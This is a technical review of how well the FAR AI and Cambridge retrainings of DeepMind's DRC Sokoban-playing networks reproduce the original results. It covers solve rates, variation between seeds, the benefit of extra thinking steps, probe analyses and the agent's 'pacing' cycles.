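A solve rate is the share of levels that an agent completes within the time limit. It is the easiest result to check in a retrained network, but it depends on the training levels, the test levels and the amount of training as well as the network's design. An average over several runs can also differ from the score of a single run. A fair comparison has to match all of these, and many of the published figures that look comparable differ in at least one.

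Average returns are a poor substitute for solve rates because they include the step penalty, which may be ten times larger in FAR AI's version of the game than in DeepMind's. Taufeeque and colleagues report a return of 10.52 points per unfiltered level for the FAR AI network at the end of training.

### Unfiltered levels

The table shows solve rates on unfiltered levels for DRC(3,3) networks that also trained on unfiltered levels.

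| Training steps | Original agents | Thinker baseline | FAR AI network | Cambridge network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 80% | 68% | | |
| 50 million | 93% | 92% | | |
| 100 million | | | 95.4% | |
| 250 million | | | | 97.3% |
| 500 million | | | 97.9% | |
| 1 billion | 99% | | 99.2% | |
| 2 billion | | | 99.3% | |

Guez and colleagues printed the original agents' scores at 20 million and 1 billion steps. The score at 50 million steps comes from Chung and colleagues, who took it from DeepMind's paper.

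After a billion steps, the original agents and the FAR AI network solve about the same share of levels. The difference of 0.2 percentage points is smaller than the sampling error of a test on 1,000 levels, and DeepMind rounded its figure to a whole percentage point. However, two agents that solve nearly every level will have similar scores even if they learned quite differently. Comparing the steep early part of their learning curves is a more demanding test, but no early step count has a printed score for both networks. Taufeeque and colleagues compared the whole curves by plotting DeepMind's over their own, and judged the two DRC(3,3) curves compatible.

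The Cambridge network's 97.3% falls between the FAR AI network's scores at 100 million and 500 million steps, about where one would expect. The agreement is only rough because the Cambridge network's learning rate had already fallen to zero. Bush and colleagues also had the trained network always take its most probable move, whereas during training it drew moves at random from its policy. This avoids occasional unlucky moves and may have raised its score slightly.

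Bush and colleagues trained two other versions of DRC for 100 million steps each. DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. DRC(1,9) was also the weaker of the two in DeepMind's runs, so the retrained agents reproduce this ranking.

### The Thinker baseline

Chung and colleagues wrote their own implementation of DRC and averaged its results over three seeds. Their baseline was 12 points behind the original agents after 20 million steps and one point behind after 50 million.

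Their scores are running averages over the latest 200 episodes of training, not results on a separate test set. Having seen levels before probably helps the agents little, because each training level comes up only once or twice if an episode lasts 30 to 50 steps on average and 50 million steps therefore allow 1 million to 1.7 million episodes. The small number of episodes in each average is a bigger concern. At a solve rate of 68%, an average over 200 episodes has a standard error of 3.3 points, or 1.9 points after averaging over three seeds. Chance could easily explain the one-point gap, but not the 12-point gap.

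Taufeeque and colleagues describe the baseline as considerably slower to learn than the original and as peaking at a lower level. The slower learning is well supported, but the claim about the lower peak depends on a run that ended at 50 million steps, when the original agents had reached only 93%. The baseline might have reached 99% with more training, but that would have taken a long time. Chung and colleagues needed about two days on a workstation with two A100 GPUs for one DRC run, so a billion steps at the same speed would take roughly 40 days.

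The slow start still shows that a competent team can build DRC from the published description and get a noticeably different learning curve. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the replication challenging. They believe they matched the original more closely because they had more time for the replication, while Chung and colleagues were also developing a new training method.

### The ResNet as a second check

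DeepMind and FAR.AI also each trained a ResNet for comparison. After a billion steps, DeepMind's ResNet solved 96% of unfiltered levels and FAR.AI's solved 95.4%. The sampling error for FAR.AI's figure is about 0.7 points, so the two results agree. Taufeeque and colleagues judged the ResNet learning curves compatible as well. If FAR.AI's training setup had favoured DRC, or had been weaker in general, its ResNet would probably have solved a different share of levels from DeepMind's.

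They give the following solve rates for their own two networks, both trained on unfiltered levels.

| Training steps | DRC(3,3), unfiltered | DRC(3,3), medium | ResNet, unfiltered | ResNet, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95.4% | 47.9% | 87.8% | 18.6% |
| 500 million | 97.9% | 66.6% | 93.1% | 39.7% |
| 1 billion | 99.2% | 70.4% | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| 2 billion | 99.3% | 76.6% | 97.9% | 59.4% |

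DRC outperforms the ResNet in FAR.AI's runs, as it did in DeepMind's. Guez and colleagues noted that after a billion steps, the ResNet failed on four times as many levels as DRC(3,3). In FAR.AI's runs, it failed on nearly six times as many (4.6% against 0.8%). Neither ratio is precise, because the agents failed on so few levels.

A faithful retraining must match the original's solve rates, but matching solve rates are weak evidence that two networks solve the puzzle in the same way. In the table, DRC(3,3) after 100 million steps and the ResNet after a billion both solved 95.4% of unfiltered levels, and they solved 47.9% and 50.0% of medium levels, respectively. Their scores were this close even though the ResNet, unlike the DRC, cannot carry a plan from one move to the next. Later in training, when each network solved 97.9% of unfiltered levels, DRC(3,3) was seven points ahead on medium levels.

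### Medium and hard levels

The retraining did not fail on medium levels, even though the FAR AI network seems to fall about 20 points short of DeepMind's printed results. The FAR AI network solved 70.4% of medium levels after a billion training steps and 76.6% after two billion. DeepMind reports 91.5% for DRC(3,3) and 94% for DRC(9,1) after a billion steps, and a best result of 95% within two billion.

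However, DeepMind trained the agents that scored 91.5% and 94% on the medium training levels, and its 95% comes from the same set of experiments. FAR AI trained its network only on unfiltered levels, most of which are much easier. The gap therefore reflects DeepMind's advantage from training on the kind of level used in the test, as well as any fault in the retraining.

The right comparison is a dashed curve in an appendix to DeepMind's paper, which shows how a DRC(3,3) trained on unfiltered levels did on medium ones. The paper doesn't list the curve's values, but readers can measure them from the plot. Two more plots in the paper contain the same kind of result. One shows how networks trained on all 900,000 unfiltered levels did on the medium set. The other, from the thinking-step experiment, includes the average score of five networks on the same 5,000 medium levels with no added steps.

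Taufeeque and colleagues compared learning curves on both unfiltered and medium levels, and judged the DRC(3,3) curves compatible, presumably on both. Agreement on medium levels is better evidence than the agreement at 99%, because scores there leave plenty of room for two networks to differ. However, they judged compatibility from a graph and did not state a margin of error.

Training length also matters more on medium levels. Between one and two billion steps, the FAR AI network gained 0.1 points on unfiltered levels and 6.2 points on medium ones. Comparing its final score with an original agent's score after one billion steps would make the retrained network look better than it should.

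The DeepMind agent that solved 80% of hard levels was the DRC(9,1) trained on medium levels, so it differs from the FAR AI and Cambridge networks in both design and training levels. Guez and colleagues give no hard-level score for a DRC(3,3) trained on unfiltered levels, so there is no original figure to compare with a retrained network's result.

None of the three retraining teams trained its main network on medium levels, so DeepMind's best medium and hard results remain unreplicated. Training a DRC(3,3) on the released medium levels for a billion steps would directly check the 91.5% result.

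### Differences between seeds

Taufeeque and colleagues trained five seeds of each design and report that training was less stable than DeepMind's, with "large error bars and pronounced oscillations over time". They left the problem for later work.

Part of the difference could come from how the two teams drew their graphs. DeepMind smoothed each run over a window of 5 million steps, then plotted the average of five runs with a 95% confidence interval. FAR.AI plotted the median of five runs, with a band from the worst run to the best. For five runs with roughly bell-shaped variation, the two bands have similar widths, so the choice of band explains little of the difference. Smoothing hides short oscillations, though, and may explain some of the original agents' apparent steadiness.

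There may also be a real difference in stability. One possible cause is the Adam optimiser setting that controls how many updates it averages over when estimating the size of gradients. DeepMind's value of 0.999 averages over roughly the last 1,000 updates, while FAR.AI's value of 0.99 averages over about 100. A shorter average can make update sizes less steady. No published run tests this explanation.

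Because of this instability, FAR.AI's printed scores depend on which seeds Taufeeque and colleagues picked for the main part of their paper, and they do not explain how they picked them. If they chose the best performers, the scores would be higher than a typical run's. The best of five runs is on average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. If scores on medium levels had a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds, for example, choosing the best seed would add about 3.5 points. On unfiltered levels the effect would be negligible, since nearly every good run is close to 99%.

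Comparing DeepMind's averaged curves with FAR.AI's median curve is fairer than comparing them with the selected network's score, and the conclusion that the results are compatible is based on that median. However, one or two failed runs out of five would lower an average but hardly change a median, so the curves could match even if FAR.AI's training fails more often than DeepMind's did.

### The smallest network does not match

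Taufeeque and colleagues found that their learning curve for DRC(1,1) did not match DeepMind's. Elsewhere they say this network performs "consistently worse overall" and refer back to the mismatch, which suggests that their DRC(1,1) performed worse than DeepMind's.

FAR.AI's tuning may explain DRC(1,1)'s shortfall. The team trained all its networks with the same settings, which it had adjusted on the ResNet and DRC(3,3), the two designs whose curves match DeepMind's. DRC(1,1) therefore used settings chosen for larger networks. If this explanation is right, DRC(3,3) matches well partly because the team tuned for it, and the same settings may not reproduce other DRC networks.

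The networks themselves may also differ. FAR.AI's DRC(1,1) has 987,525 parameters, a little over half of DeepMind's figure. If the original agents had the larger, joined form of the shortcut from the encoder, it accounted for almost half of the original DRC(1,1)'s parameters. DeepMind tested removing the shortcut only on DRC(3,3), and DRC(1,1) might rely on it more because it makes only one pass through one memory layer.

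The mismatch weakens any comparison between large and small networks that uses FAR.AI's pair. If FAR.AI's DRC(1,1) is weaker than DeepMind's, the benefit of more layers and passes will look larger than it was in the original agents. The mismatch is not direct evidence against FAR.AI's DRC(3,3) network.

### More boxes and larger boards

DeepMind and FAR.AI both tested whether DRC(3,3) could solve puzzles beyond the kind it had trained on, but they changed different things.

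Guez and colleagues kept the board at its usual size and raised the number of boxes from four to seven. The solve rate of DRC(3,3) fell by 3.5% and stayed above 90%, while that of DRC(1,1) fell by 18.5% to below 80%. They cite a drop of 34% for I2A, which uses a learned model of the game. The network needed no changes because extra boxes do not alter the size of its input.

Taufeeque and colleagues removed the fully connected layer because it cannot process the larger boards they wanted to test. They instead chose moves using probes, which are linear classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations.

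They had found that the third memory layer represents the agent's next move at individual squares after the last tick. For each of the four moves, a probe reads every square and gives an output there. The modified network then combines these outputs into one score for each move a:

$$z_a = 1.21\,\bar{p}_a - 0.06\,\max(p_a) + 0.21\,q_a + b_a$$

Here $\bar{p}_a$ is the average probe output over the board, $\max(p_a)$ is the largest output, $q_a$ is the share of squares with a positive output, and $b_a$ is a constant for that move. Taufeeque and colleagues fitted the weights on 3,000 Boxoban levels to make the scores reproduce the removed layer's choices. The substitute reached 83% accuracy on those levels and 77.9% on medium validation levels. At the lower rate, it would choose differently from the original layer six or seven times in a 30-move solution. Some of those differences are harmless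 because a player can often make the same moves in a different order.

The modified network played Sokoban levels from a public collection gathered by Borgar Þorsteinsson, with up to 1,000 steps allowed on large boards.

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides longer than 10 squares | 64 of 484 | 13% |
| One side longer than 10 squares | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Within the original size | 221 of 486 | 45% |

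The last row shows that board size is only part of the difficulty. The modified network failed on more than half of the levels that were no larger than its training boards. Results also varied widely between sets in the collection. The network solved 87% of a set made for children, in which no level has more than five boxes, and none of the 50 levels in a set called "Sokoban". In one of the easier sets, it solved 14 of the 19 levels larger than 10x10, including one that was 18x21.

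Taufeeque and colleagues built simple levels to separate size from difficulty. The agent has to push boxes along a zig-zag path through a series of vertical lanes. The route is obvious to a person but gets longer as the board grows. The network solved these levels up to 15x15, which has five lanes, and failed from 16x16 onwards, even with extra thinking steps. On the larger boards it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but did not find the rest of the route. The memory layers can therefore handle routes longer than those in training, up to a limit.

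DeepMind's loss of 3.5% and FAR.AI's 13% on large boards measure different abilities. DeepMind tested complete agents on boards of the familiar size, with mainly the number of boxes changed. FAR.AI tested the memory layers with a substitute for the final layer, on levels that differed from the training set in size, layout and often the number of boxes. A failure in FAR.AI's test could come from the memory layers, the substitute, or a level that the original agents would also fail to solve.

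The low score on large boards is therefore not evidence that the FAR AI network generalises worse than the originals, and the successes do not replicate DeepMind's result. A proper replication would run the unmodified FAR AI network on 10x10 levels with seven boxes. Someone would have to generate those levels first, because every released Boxoban level has four boxes.

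## Testing whether extra thinking steps help

To test whether thinking steps improve play, an experimenter adds k of them at the start of a level and then lets the agent play as usual. The experimenter repeats the same levels with every value of k, so the runs being compared differ only in thinking time.

Guez and colleagues added thinking steps by forcing the agent to take no-ops. If these counted towards the 120-step limit, as ordinary actions do, ten of them left only 110 steps to solve the level, which could only make the gain smaller. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues fed the opening board to the network repeatedly, apparently without applying the step penalty. With six thinking steps, the FAR AI agent solved half of all medium levels with exactly the same return as without them.

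Training included no thinking steps, but each network learned to carry its memory from one move to the next, so it could already continue a computation while the agent walked to its first box.

### Gains in the original and retrained networks

All the networks in the table trained on unfiltered levels. The changes are in percentage points.

| Network | Medium levels tested | Thinking steps | Change in solve rate |
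|---|---|---|---|
| Original DRC agents, five networks | 5,000 | Up to 10 | About +5 |
| DeepMind's fully connected LSTM | 5,000 | Up to 10 | No gain |
| FAR AI network, DRC(3,3) | 50,000 | 6 | +4.6 |
| FAR.AI's DRC(1,1) | Number not stated | Best of several | A gain, plotted only |
| Cambridge network, DRC(3,3) | 1,000 | 1 to 5 | A gain, plotted only |
| Cambridge team's DRC(9,1) | Number not stated | 5 | +5.3 |
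| Cambridge team's DRC(1,9) | Number not stated | 5 | +0.8 |

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tried nine different numbers of thinking steps between 0 and 16. The FAR AI network solved 76.6% of medium levels without thinking steps and 81.3% with six, its best result. According to *Pacing outside the box*, performance levelled off or declined slightly with more than six steps.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues put DeepMind's gain at 4.5 points, almost the same as their own. The close match is partly luck. The FAR AI network's gain on medium levels shrank during training, and Guez and colleagues do not say how long they had trained the networks in this test. If they had trained them for a billion steps, it would be fairer to compare them with the FAR AI network at a billion steps, when its gain was probably somewhat larger.

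The choice of levels also makes a gain more likely. DeepMind filtered the medium set with a DRC(1,1) that made a single pass over each board and could carry nothing forward, so the filter kept levels on which one pass is rarely enough. The main agents already solve about 99% of unfiltered levels, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Every team used the same medium set, so this doesn't bias the comparison between original and retrained networks, but the 5-point gain doesn't measure how much thinking helps on Sokoban levels in general.

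Bush and colleagues tested the Cambridge network with zero to five thinking steps on 1,000 medium and 1,000 hard levels, and report that it performs better when it has to think first. They show the solve rates only in a graph, so there are no exact numbers to compare with DeepMind's. The test is still a useful second replication because the Cambridge network trained for an eighth as long as the FAR AI network and received the board in a different form.

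Extra thinking steps also help DRC(1,1). FAR.AI's version showed an effect similar to DRC(3,3)'s, which agrees with DeepMind's result for DRC(1,1). So the benefit doesn't require several layers or several ticks per move. However, the overall learning curve of FAR.AI's DRC(1,1) did not match DeepMind's.

The retraining teams do not appear to have repeated one part of the experiment, DeepMind's comparison with an ordinary LSTM. That LSTM had flat memory, one layer and one tick per move. Extra thinking steps did not help it, so they do not improve every network that has a memory. But the LSTM was a weak player. Even the three-layer version, which eventually reached 74% on unfiltered levels, solved only 5% after 20 million training steps. Most medium levels may have been too hard for the small LSTM however many extra steps it was given. FAR.AI's comparison network, the ResNet, cannot use thinking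 steps because it has no memory between moves.

### Whether chance could produce the gain

Thinking steps do not help on every level. With six thinking steps, the FAR AI network solved 29% of the medium levels it had failed without them, but it failed 3% of those it had solved. These are 6.87% and 2.23% of the full set of 50,000 levels.

These two rates are enough to calculate how much the gain would vary with a different sample of levels. Score each level +1 if thinking turns a failure into a success, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if the outcome stays the same. The average score is the gain. If a and b are the shares of levels that switch to success and to failure, the standard error over n levels is

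$$\sqrt{\frac{a + b - (a-b)^2}{n}}$$

With a = 0.0687, b = 0.0223 and n = 5,000, the standard error is 0.42 percentage points. Testing each value of k on a different set of 5,000 levels would roughly double it. DeepMind did not publish the two rates for its networks, but if they were similar to FAR.AI's, a gain of 5 points is about 12 standard errors, so the sampling of levels cannot explain it. For FAR.AI's test on 50,000 levels, the standard error is 0.13 points, so picking the best of the tested values of k cannot have inflated the result by much.

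The Cambridge tests are less precise. At FAR.AI's rates, testing on 1,000 levels gives a standard error of 0.9 points. If Bush and colleagues also used 1,000 levels for their other designs, DRC(9,1)'s gain of 5.3 points is clear, but DRC(1,9)'s gain of 0.8 could easily be chance.

The same rates are evidence that thinking steps do more than disturb the agent's play and so give it a second try at levels it happened to fail. On levels where the agent has an even chance of success, a random disturbance would turn about as many successes into failures as failures into successes. On a set where the agent succeeds three times out of four, a random disturbance would be more likely to lower the overall solve rate than raise it. In FAR.AI's test, about 3,400 levels switched from failure to success and 1,100 from success to failure.

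These results don't show how much the gain varies from one trained network to another. Testing one network on more levels gives a more precise measurement of that network only. DeepMind tested five networks, while FAR.AI trained five seeds of DRC(3,3) and reported the thinking test for the seed it had selected. The Cambridge result also comes from a single DRC(3,3). If the gain varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, for example, one network could show a gain of 4.6 points when the average for its training setup was 2 or 7. Running the test on FAR.AI's other seeds would show how much the gain varies and would require no further training.

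Two other teams trained DRC(3,3) with different encoders and settings, and each got a network that plays better after extra passes over a board it has already seen. DeepMind's behavioural result was therefore not specific to its code or its five networks. It is less certain that the design consistently produces a gain of the same size. The match also doesn't show what the extra passes do, since they could do different things in two networks with identical gains.

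### How the effect develops in training

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues repeated the test at many points in training and tracked the difference in solve rate between eight thinking steps and none. The benefit on medium levels was already large after 70 million training steps and then slowly shrank, while the benefit on hard levels kept growing.

Bush and colleagues looked more closely at early training. They saved the Cambridge network after every million steps for the first 50 million, and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each saved copy solved with five thinking steps than with none. The benefit became reliable during this period, at about the time when probes could read future moves well from the network's memory. Each copy's result is uncertain by about a point, but the trend over 50 copies does not depend on any single copy. Both teams therefore found that the ability emerges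 long before the network reaches its final strength.

Part of the later decline on medium levels would happen even if thinking steps stayed just as useful, because the network failed fewer levels as it trained. The FAR AI network failed 52% of medium levels after 100 million steps and 23% at the end of training. If thinking steps had always rescued 29% of failures, as they did at the end, the share of all medium levels rescued would still have fallen from about 15% to 7%. The fully trained network solved only 42.8% of hard levels, leaving many failures that thinking steps might rescue. Early in training, the network probably couldn't solve many hard levels even with extra steps, but became able to as it improved.

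Garriga-Alonso and colleagues speculate about two possible causes. As training continues, the network may need less thinking time for easier levels, and it may also learn to take extra time by itself when a level requires it. The first could explain a decline in the benefit of extra steps on medium levels alone. The second should also reduce the benefit on hard levels, unless those levels need more time than the agent ever takes by itself.

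### Thinking and greedy play

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues propose that, without thinking steps, the agent sometimes acts on a plan for only some of the boxes. This puts some boxes on the wrong targets and makes the level unsolvable. In one medium level they examined, the agent first pushed a box one square to the right. It then pushed a second box onto its target, but by then a third box could no longer reach the target it needed. When given six thinking steps, the agent dealt with the second box first and solved the level.

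To look for the same pattern across many levels, they recorded how long the agent took to place its first, second, third and fourth box. On levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but not without them, it placed the first three boxes later when given those steps, as expected if thinking prevents hasty pushes. Averaged over all medium levels, however, the agent placed all four boxes sooner with thinking, so thinking does not slow it down in general.

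On the rescued levels, the agent placed the fourth box earlier with thinking steps, which *Pacing outside the box* presents as the benefit of a slower start. This result is hard to interpret because a level ends as soon as all four boxes are on targets. On a level that the agent fails, a fourth box can reach a target only if another box has come off one, so the average time for the fourth box without thinking steps must come from a small and unusual group of levels. The delay in placing the first box is better evidence, because the agent probably places at least one box on nearly every level.

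Thinking steps also affect the agent's return on levels that it solves with or without them. With six thinking steps, its return was higher on about a quarter of these levels, lower on 7%, and the same on the rest. On one of the levels with a lower return, the agent pushed the boxes in a worse order after thinking. It started with a different box, then had to walk back across the board for one that it would otherwise have pushed on the way.

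It may seem odd that training leaves an agent hasty when a short wait would help it. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point to the penalty on every step, but the discount is enough on its own. Let q be the agent's chance of solving a level if it starts at once, and q' its chance after waiting k steps. If we count only the 10 points for finishing and the step penalties, and treat the time limit as far away, a wait of k steps multiplies the advantage of success over failure by $\gamma^k$. Waiting then pays only if

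$$\gamma^k q' > q$$

For six steps of thinking to increase the return at $\gamma = 0.97$, q' has to be about 1.2 times q. Thinking raised the FAR AI network's solve rate on medium levels by a factor of only 1.06, and there was almost nothing left to gain on the unfiltered levels it trained on. So an agent that waited six steps on every level would get a lower return than one that started at once. The condition doesn't depend on the size of the step penalty, so the same holds for DeepMind's agents. Thinking looks attractive in the experiment because the extra steps don't count against the agent.

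Waiting could still pay on particular levels, if the agent could tell which ones it was about to fail.

### Which levels need more thinking

If thinking steps let the network work further ahead, levels with long solutions should need more of them. To test this, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues used A*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising positions first, to find shortest solutions. They grouped the 50,000 medium levels by the number of thinking steps at which the FAR AI network first solved them. On average, the shortest solution was longer for levels that needed more thinking steps.

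We would expect part of this pattern regardless of what thinking does. The levels the network solves without thinking are by definition the easier ones, and long solutions give an agent more chances to go wrong. The trend among levels that need one step, two steps and so on is more informative, though a level on which the agent rarely succeeds will still tend to appear in a later group just because it takes more tries. FAR.AI's DRC(1,1) also solved more levels with extra steps, but the added levels did not have longer solutions as the number of steps rose. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues take this as a sign that the smaller network cannot plan as far ahead, however long it runs.

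FAR.AI also compared thinking steps with the number of positions A* examined before finding a solution, and the relation was weak and noisy. If the network searched as A* does, the levels where A* examined the most positions should also have needed the most thinking. But the number of positions A* examines depends on how it ranks them. FAR.AI's version estimated the remaining effort by adding up the distance from each box to its nearest target, ignoring walls and the fact that two boxes cannot share a target. A level where this estimate is poor need not be difficult for a network with better rules of thumb. The weak relation therefore rules out a close copy of this search, but not planning by another method.

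### Whether the memory only needs time to settle

The gain may have a simpler explanation than planning. The network's memory contains only zeros at the start of a level, and after several moves it contains values typical of most of its training. Perhaps the first few moves are poor only because the memory has not yet reached its usual range, and thinking steps help by letting it get there before the agent has to act.

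Training gives the network some protection against this, because it had to make a first move from an empty memory on every training level, tens of millions of times for the FAR AI network. But it had only three ticks to compute each first move, and more training can't remove a limit on how quickly the memory fills.

The course of training only partly fits this explanation. If a network gradually learned to cope with an empty memory, thinking steps would help it less and less, as happened with the FAR AI network on medium levels. But on hard levels, thinking steps helped that network more as training went on, even though its memory starts empty there too. The relation with solution length is also evidence against settling, but it is not decisive, because a few poor opening moves might do more damage on a long and difficult level.

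DeepMind's LSTM also started each level with an empty memory and gained nothing from extra steps. So not every recurrent network is held back by needing to settle, although the LSTM's weak play again limits how much we can conclude from this.

The results for the Cambridge team's other two designs are consistent with both settling and planning. DRC(1,9), which runs nine ticks before its first move, gained little or nothing from extra thinking steps, while DRC(9,1), which runs only one, gained 5.3 points. Settling could explain this difference if the memory needs a certain number of ticks to settle. Planning could also explain it, because a network that has already had nine ticks to work out a plan may have less use for more.

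The number of steps that help is also evidence about whether settling explains the gains. The FAR AI network's solve rate rose until it had run 18 extra ticks, which is a long time for a memory of this size just to fill up. Results on larger boards are mixed. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues gave the modified network, with its substitute for the final layer, between 2 and 128 thinking steps on levels from the public collection. On most sets, two to four steps helped a little and more steps added nothing, which settling could explain. In the set made for children, for example, two steps raised the number of solved levels from 53 to 57 out of 61. But the network solved one level only with 32 steps or more, and another only with 128. It also failed one level with 32 or more steps that it had solved with up to 16. Settling does not explain changes that late, although these are three levels picked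 out from more than a thousand.

Evidence from later in a level would separate the explanations better, because by then the memory has long been in its usual range. The FAR AI agent sometimes walks in a circle mid-level, and replacing the circle with thinking steps often leaves the later moves unchanged. The network evidently still uses extra time after the opening. The future moves that probes read from the memory also become more accurate during thinking steps, which suggests that the network does some work on the particular board during the extra ticks.

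A direct test would show the network a different board for six steps, then switch to the real one and let the agent play. This would fill the memory without giving the network time to work on the real level. If the gain comes from the memory settling, most of the gain should remain. If the network uses the extra steps to work on the level, the gain should disappear, and the agent might play worse because its memory would hold a plan for the wrong board. The retraining teams do not describe such a test. Anyone could run one on the FAR AI network, whose weights are public, but only DeepMind could run one on the original agents.

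## Pacing, a behaviour reported only for a retrained agent

In some Sokoban levels, the FAR AI agent seems to take extra time without being forced to. It has no action for standing still, so it walks in a cycle and returns to the same square without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. Guez and colleagues report nothing like it for the original agents.

### Where the cycles occur

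Taufeeque and colleagues ran the agent on the medium validation levels and recorded every cycle, meaning a stretch of play that returned the game to an earlier state. Merging overlapping cycles left 13,702. If they ran all 50,000 levels, at most 27% contained a cycle, so pacing was fairly common but absent from most levels.

Most cycles start within the first five steps of a level. The slides for a 2026 conference talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, give a median starting step of 4 and a mean of 8.3. Extra time should be most useful this early, because the agent has usually not yet made a push it cannot undo. On one medium level, the agent walked back and forth between several squares before its first push. When given six thinking steps, it went straight to the first box.

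The early starts are also evidence against the explanation that the agent circles because it has made the level unsolvable and has nothing useful left to do. The agent fails about 11,700 of the medium levels. If it usually spent the rest of those levels circling, late cycles would be about as common as early ones and the median would be much higher than 4. Either the agent does something else on unsolvable levels or those cycles are left out of the count. It may keep pushing boxes, as in one level that Taufeeque and colleagues show, where it tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target.

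FAR.AI's DRC(1,1) also paces at the start of levels, so the behaviour does not depend on having three layers or three ticks per move. However, FAR.AI trained the DRC(1,1) and the DRC(3,3) with the same code and on the same version of the game.

### Replacing cycles with thinking steps

If the agent paces to gain computing time, it should pace less when it gets that time in another way. Taufeeque and colleagues first tested this at the start of levels. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of the cycles that otherwise began in the first five steps. For the smaller DRC(1,1) network, extra thinking steps removed a little over 60%. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that more of this network's cycles are accidental.

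Their second test replaces one cycle at a time. Just before the agent would start a cycle of N steps, the experimenters give it N thinking steps instead. Afterwards the player and boxes are exactly where the cycle would have left them, and the network has run for the same number of ticks. The only difference is that the network received the same board N times, instead of boards showing the player moving. On at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the same path as it had after the cycle, for 30 steps or more.

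So in most cases the walk contributes nothing that thinking steps do not. Thirty steps is also a long time for two runs to agree, since a typical solution is about that long. The test does not show that the agent needed all N steps. Giving it half as many and checking whether the path stayed the same would help to show whether it did.

The 2024 announcement, *Pacing outside the box*, states that 82.39% of cycles "disappeared" when thinking steps replaced them. This is the share of cases in which the agent started no new cycle during the N steps after the thinking steps. The lower figure in the 2025 version of the paper, 60%, measures something different, so the two do not conflict. An agent can avoid a new cycle and still take a different route to the solution.

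Taufeeque and colleagues compare the 82.4% with the 98.8% of runs that contain no further cycle in the N steps after an ordinary cycle. They take the high rate as a sign that the agent has had the time it needed. But merging makes this comparison uneven, so the 82.4% is better evidence by itself. If the agent keeps circling through the same positions, the extra laps count as part of the first cycle, so a second one will rarely follow it. A lap that comes after thinking steps has no earlier cycle to merge with and counts as new.

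### Taking time or changing course

Both tests' results could also be explained without training having taught the agent to delay. The agent might walk in a cycle because it sets off towards one box, changes its plan on the way, and turns back. Thinking steps would remove this cycle too, because the plan would change before the agent moved.

Suboptimal play also produces cycles, at least occasionally. Taufeeque and colleagues built a small level with one box and two equally good routes. The agent took three steps right, returned to its starting point and went left. They call this suboptimal play and do not count it as evidence of pacing, but a program that looks for repeated states would record a six-step cycle.

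If the agent paces because it learned to delay, then training taught it to use more computation on levels that need it. If it paces only because it changes course, the extra computation still improves its plan, but the cycle is an unwanted result of starting too early.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that training would have removed the cycles if they were merely waste. Their ResNet almost never walks in cycles, so training was long enough to eliminate them. But training put very different pressure on the two networks. A ResNet has no memory, so it responds to the same board the same way each time and could get stuck in a cycle and lose the level. A DRC's memory has changed by the time it returns to the same board, so it can move on after losing only a few steps.

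The network's plan improves faster while the agent paces. Taufeeque and colleagues measured this with a probe that predicts which way boxes will move. They scored the probe with F1, which combines how many of its predictions are right with how many of the true cases it finds. The probe gets more accurate as a level goes on, but its F1 rose by 1.40 percentage points per step during pacing cycles, compared with 0.84 points at the same time steps on levels without a cycle there. The comparison did not match the quality of the plan, so part of the difference could arise because cycles happen when the plan is still poor and has more room to improve. Faster improvement also fits an agent that is partway through changing course.

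They also trained a probe to tell from the network's activations whether the agent was in a cycle. It reached an F1 of 31.0%, while always answering "yes" would score 12.8%. They conclude that the network does not represent whether it is pacing. But they left the first five steps of each level, when most cycles begin, out of the probe's training data. A probe trained on those steps would be a fairer test.

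### Retraining with a no-op

The most useful evidence comes from new training runs in which Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network an extra action that leaves the player where it is. They tried penalties between 0.05 and 0.1 points for this action, compared with 0.1 for an ordinary move. The runs used three seeds and lasted 800 million steps.

The new agents replaced many of the steps in cycles with no-ops, and the total of no-ops and cycle steps stayed roughly constant. An agent that cycles only because it changes course would have little reason to do this, since a no-op does not help it turn around. The substitution is easier to explain if training rewards a certain amount of delay and the agent uses whatever action provides it. Some cycles remained, and some of these may well be changes of course.

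The total stayed constant even though a no-op could carry a much smaller penalty than a move. After discounting, six no-ops at the start of a level, at a penalty of 0.05 each, lose 0.28 fewer points than six moves at 0.1 each. If the penalty limited the delay, the agents should have delayed longer when it was smaller.

The retrained agents solved 60% to 70% of levels. These were presumably medium levels, because a DRC(3,3) with this much training solves nearly all unfiltered levels. The original FAR AI network solved a similar share of medium levels at a comparable point in training, so the no-op does not seem to have made the agents noticeably stronger. This is the expected result if the no-op only replaced a slightly clumsier way of waiting.

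### Whether the original agents would have paced

DeepMind's agents almost certainly had a no-op during training, so they could have waited without moving. Their game may also have had a smaller step penalty than FAR.AI's, 0.01 points instead of 0.1. That would make little difference to the points lost through a single wasted step or a longer delay.

Suppose the 10 points for finishing are 30 steps away. At a discount of 0.97 they are worth 4.01 points now. If the agent first spends six steps waiting or pacing, they are 36 steps away and worth 3.34. The delay also adds six penalties of p points each at the end of the level, so its full price is

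$$10\,(0.97^{30} - 0.97^{36}) + p \sum_{i=31}^{36} 0.97^i \approx 0.67 + 2.17\,p$$

The table gives the price of shorter and longer delays as well, in points.

| Steps of delay | Lost from the finishing reward | Added penalties at 0.1 | Added penalties at 0.01 | Total at 0.1 | Total at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
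| 12 | 1.23 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1.62 | 1.27 |

Making the penalty ten times smaller reduces the reward lost to a six-step delay by only about 22%. This calculation leaves out the rewards for placing single boxes. A delay postpones those too, which adds the same loss under both penalties and makes the size of the penalty matter even less. Under either penalty, the original agents had nearly the same reason to delay as the FAR AI agent, if extra time helped them about as much.

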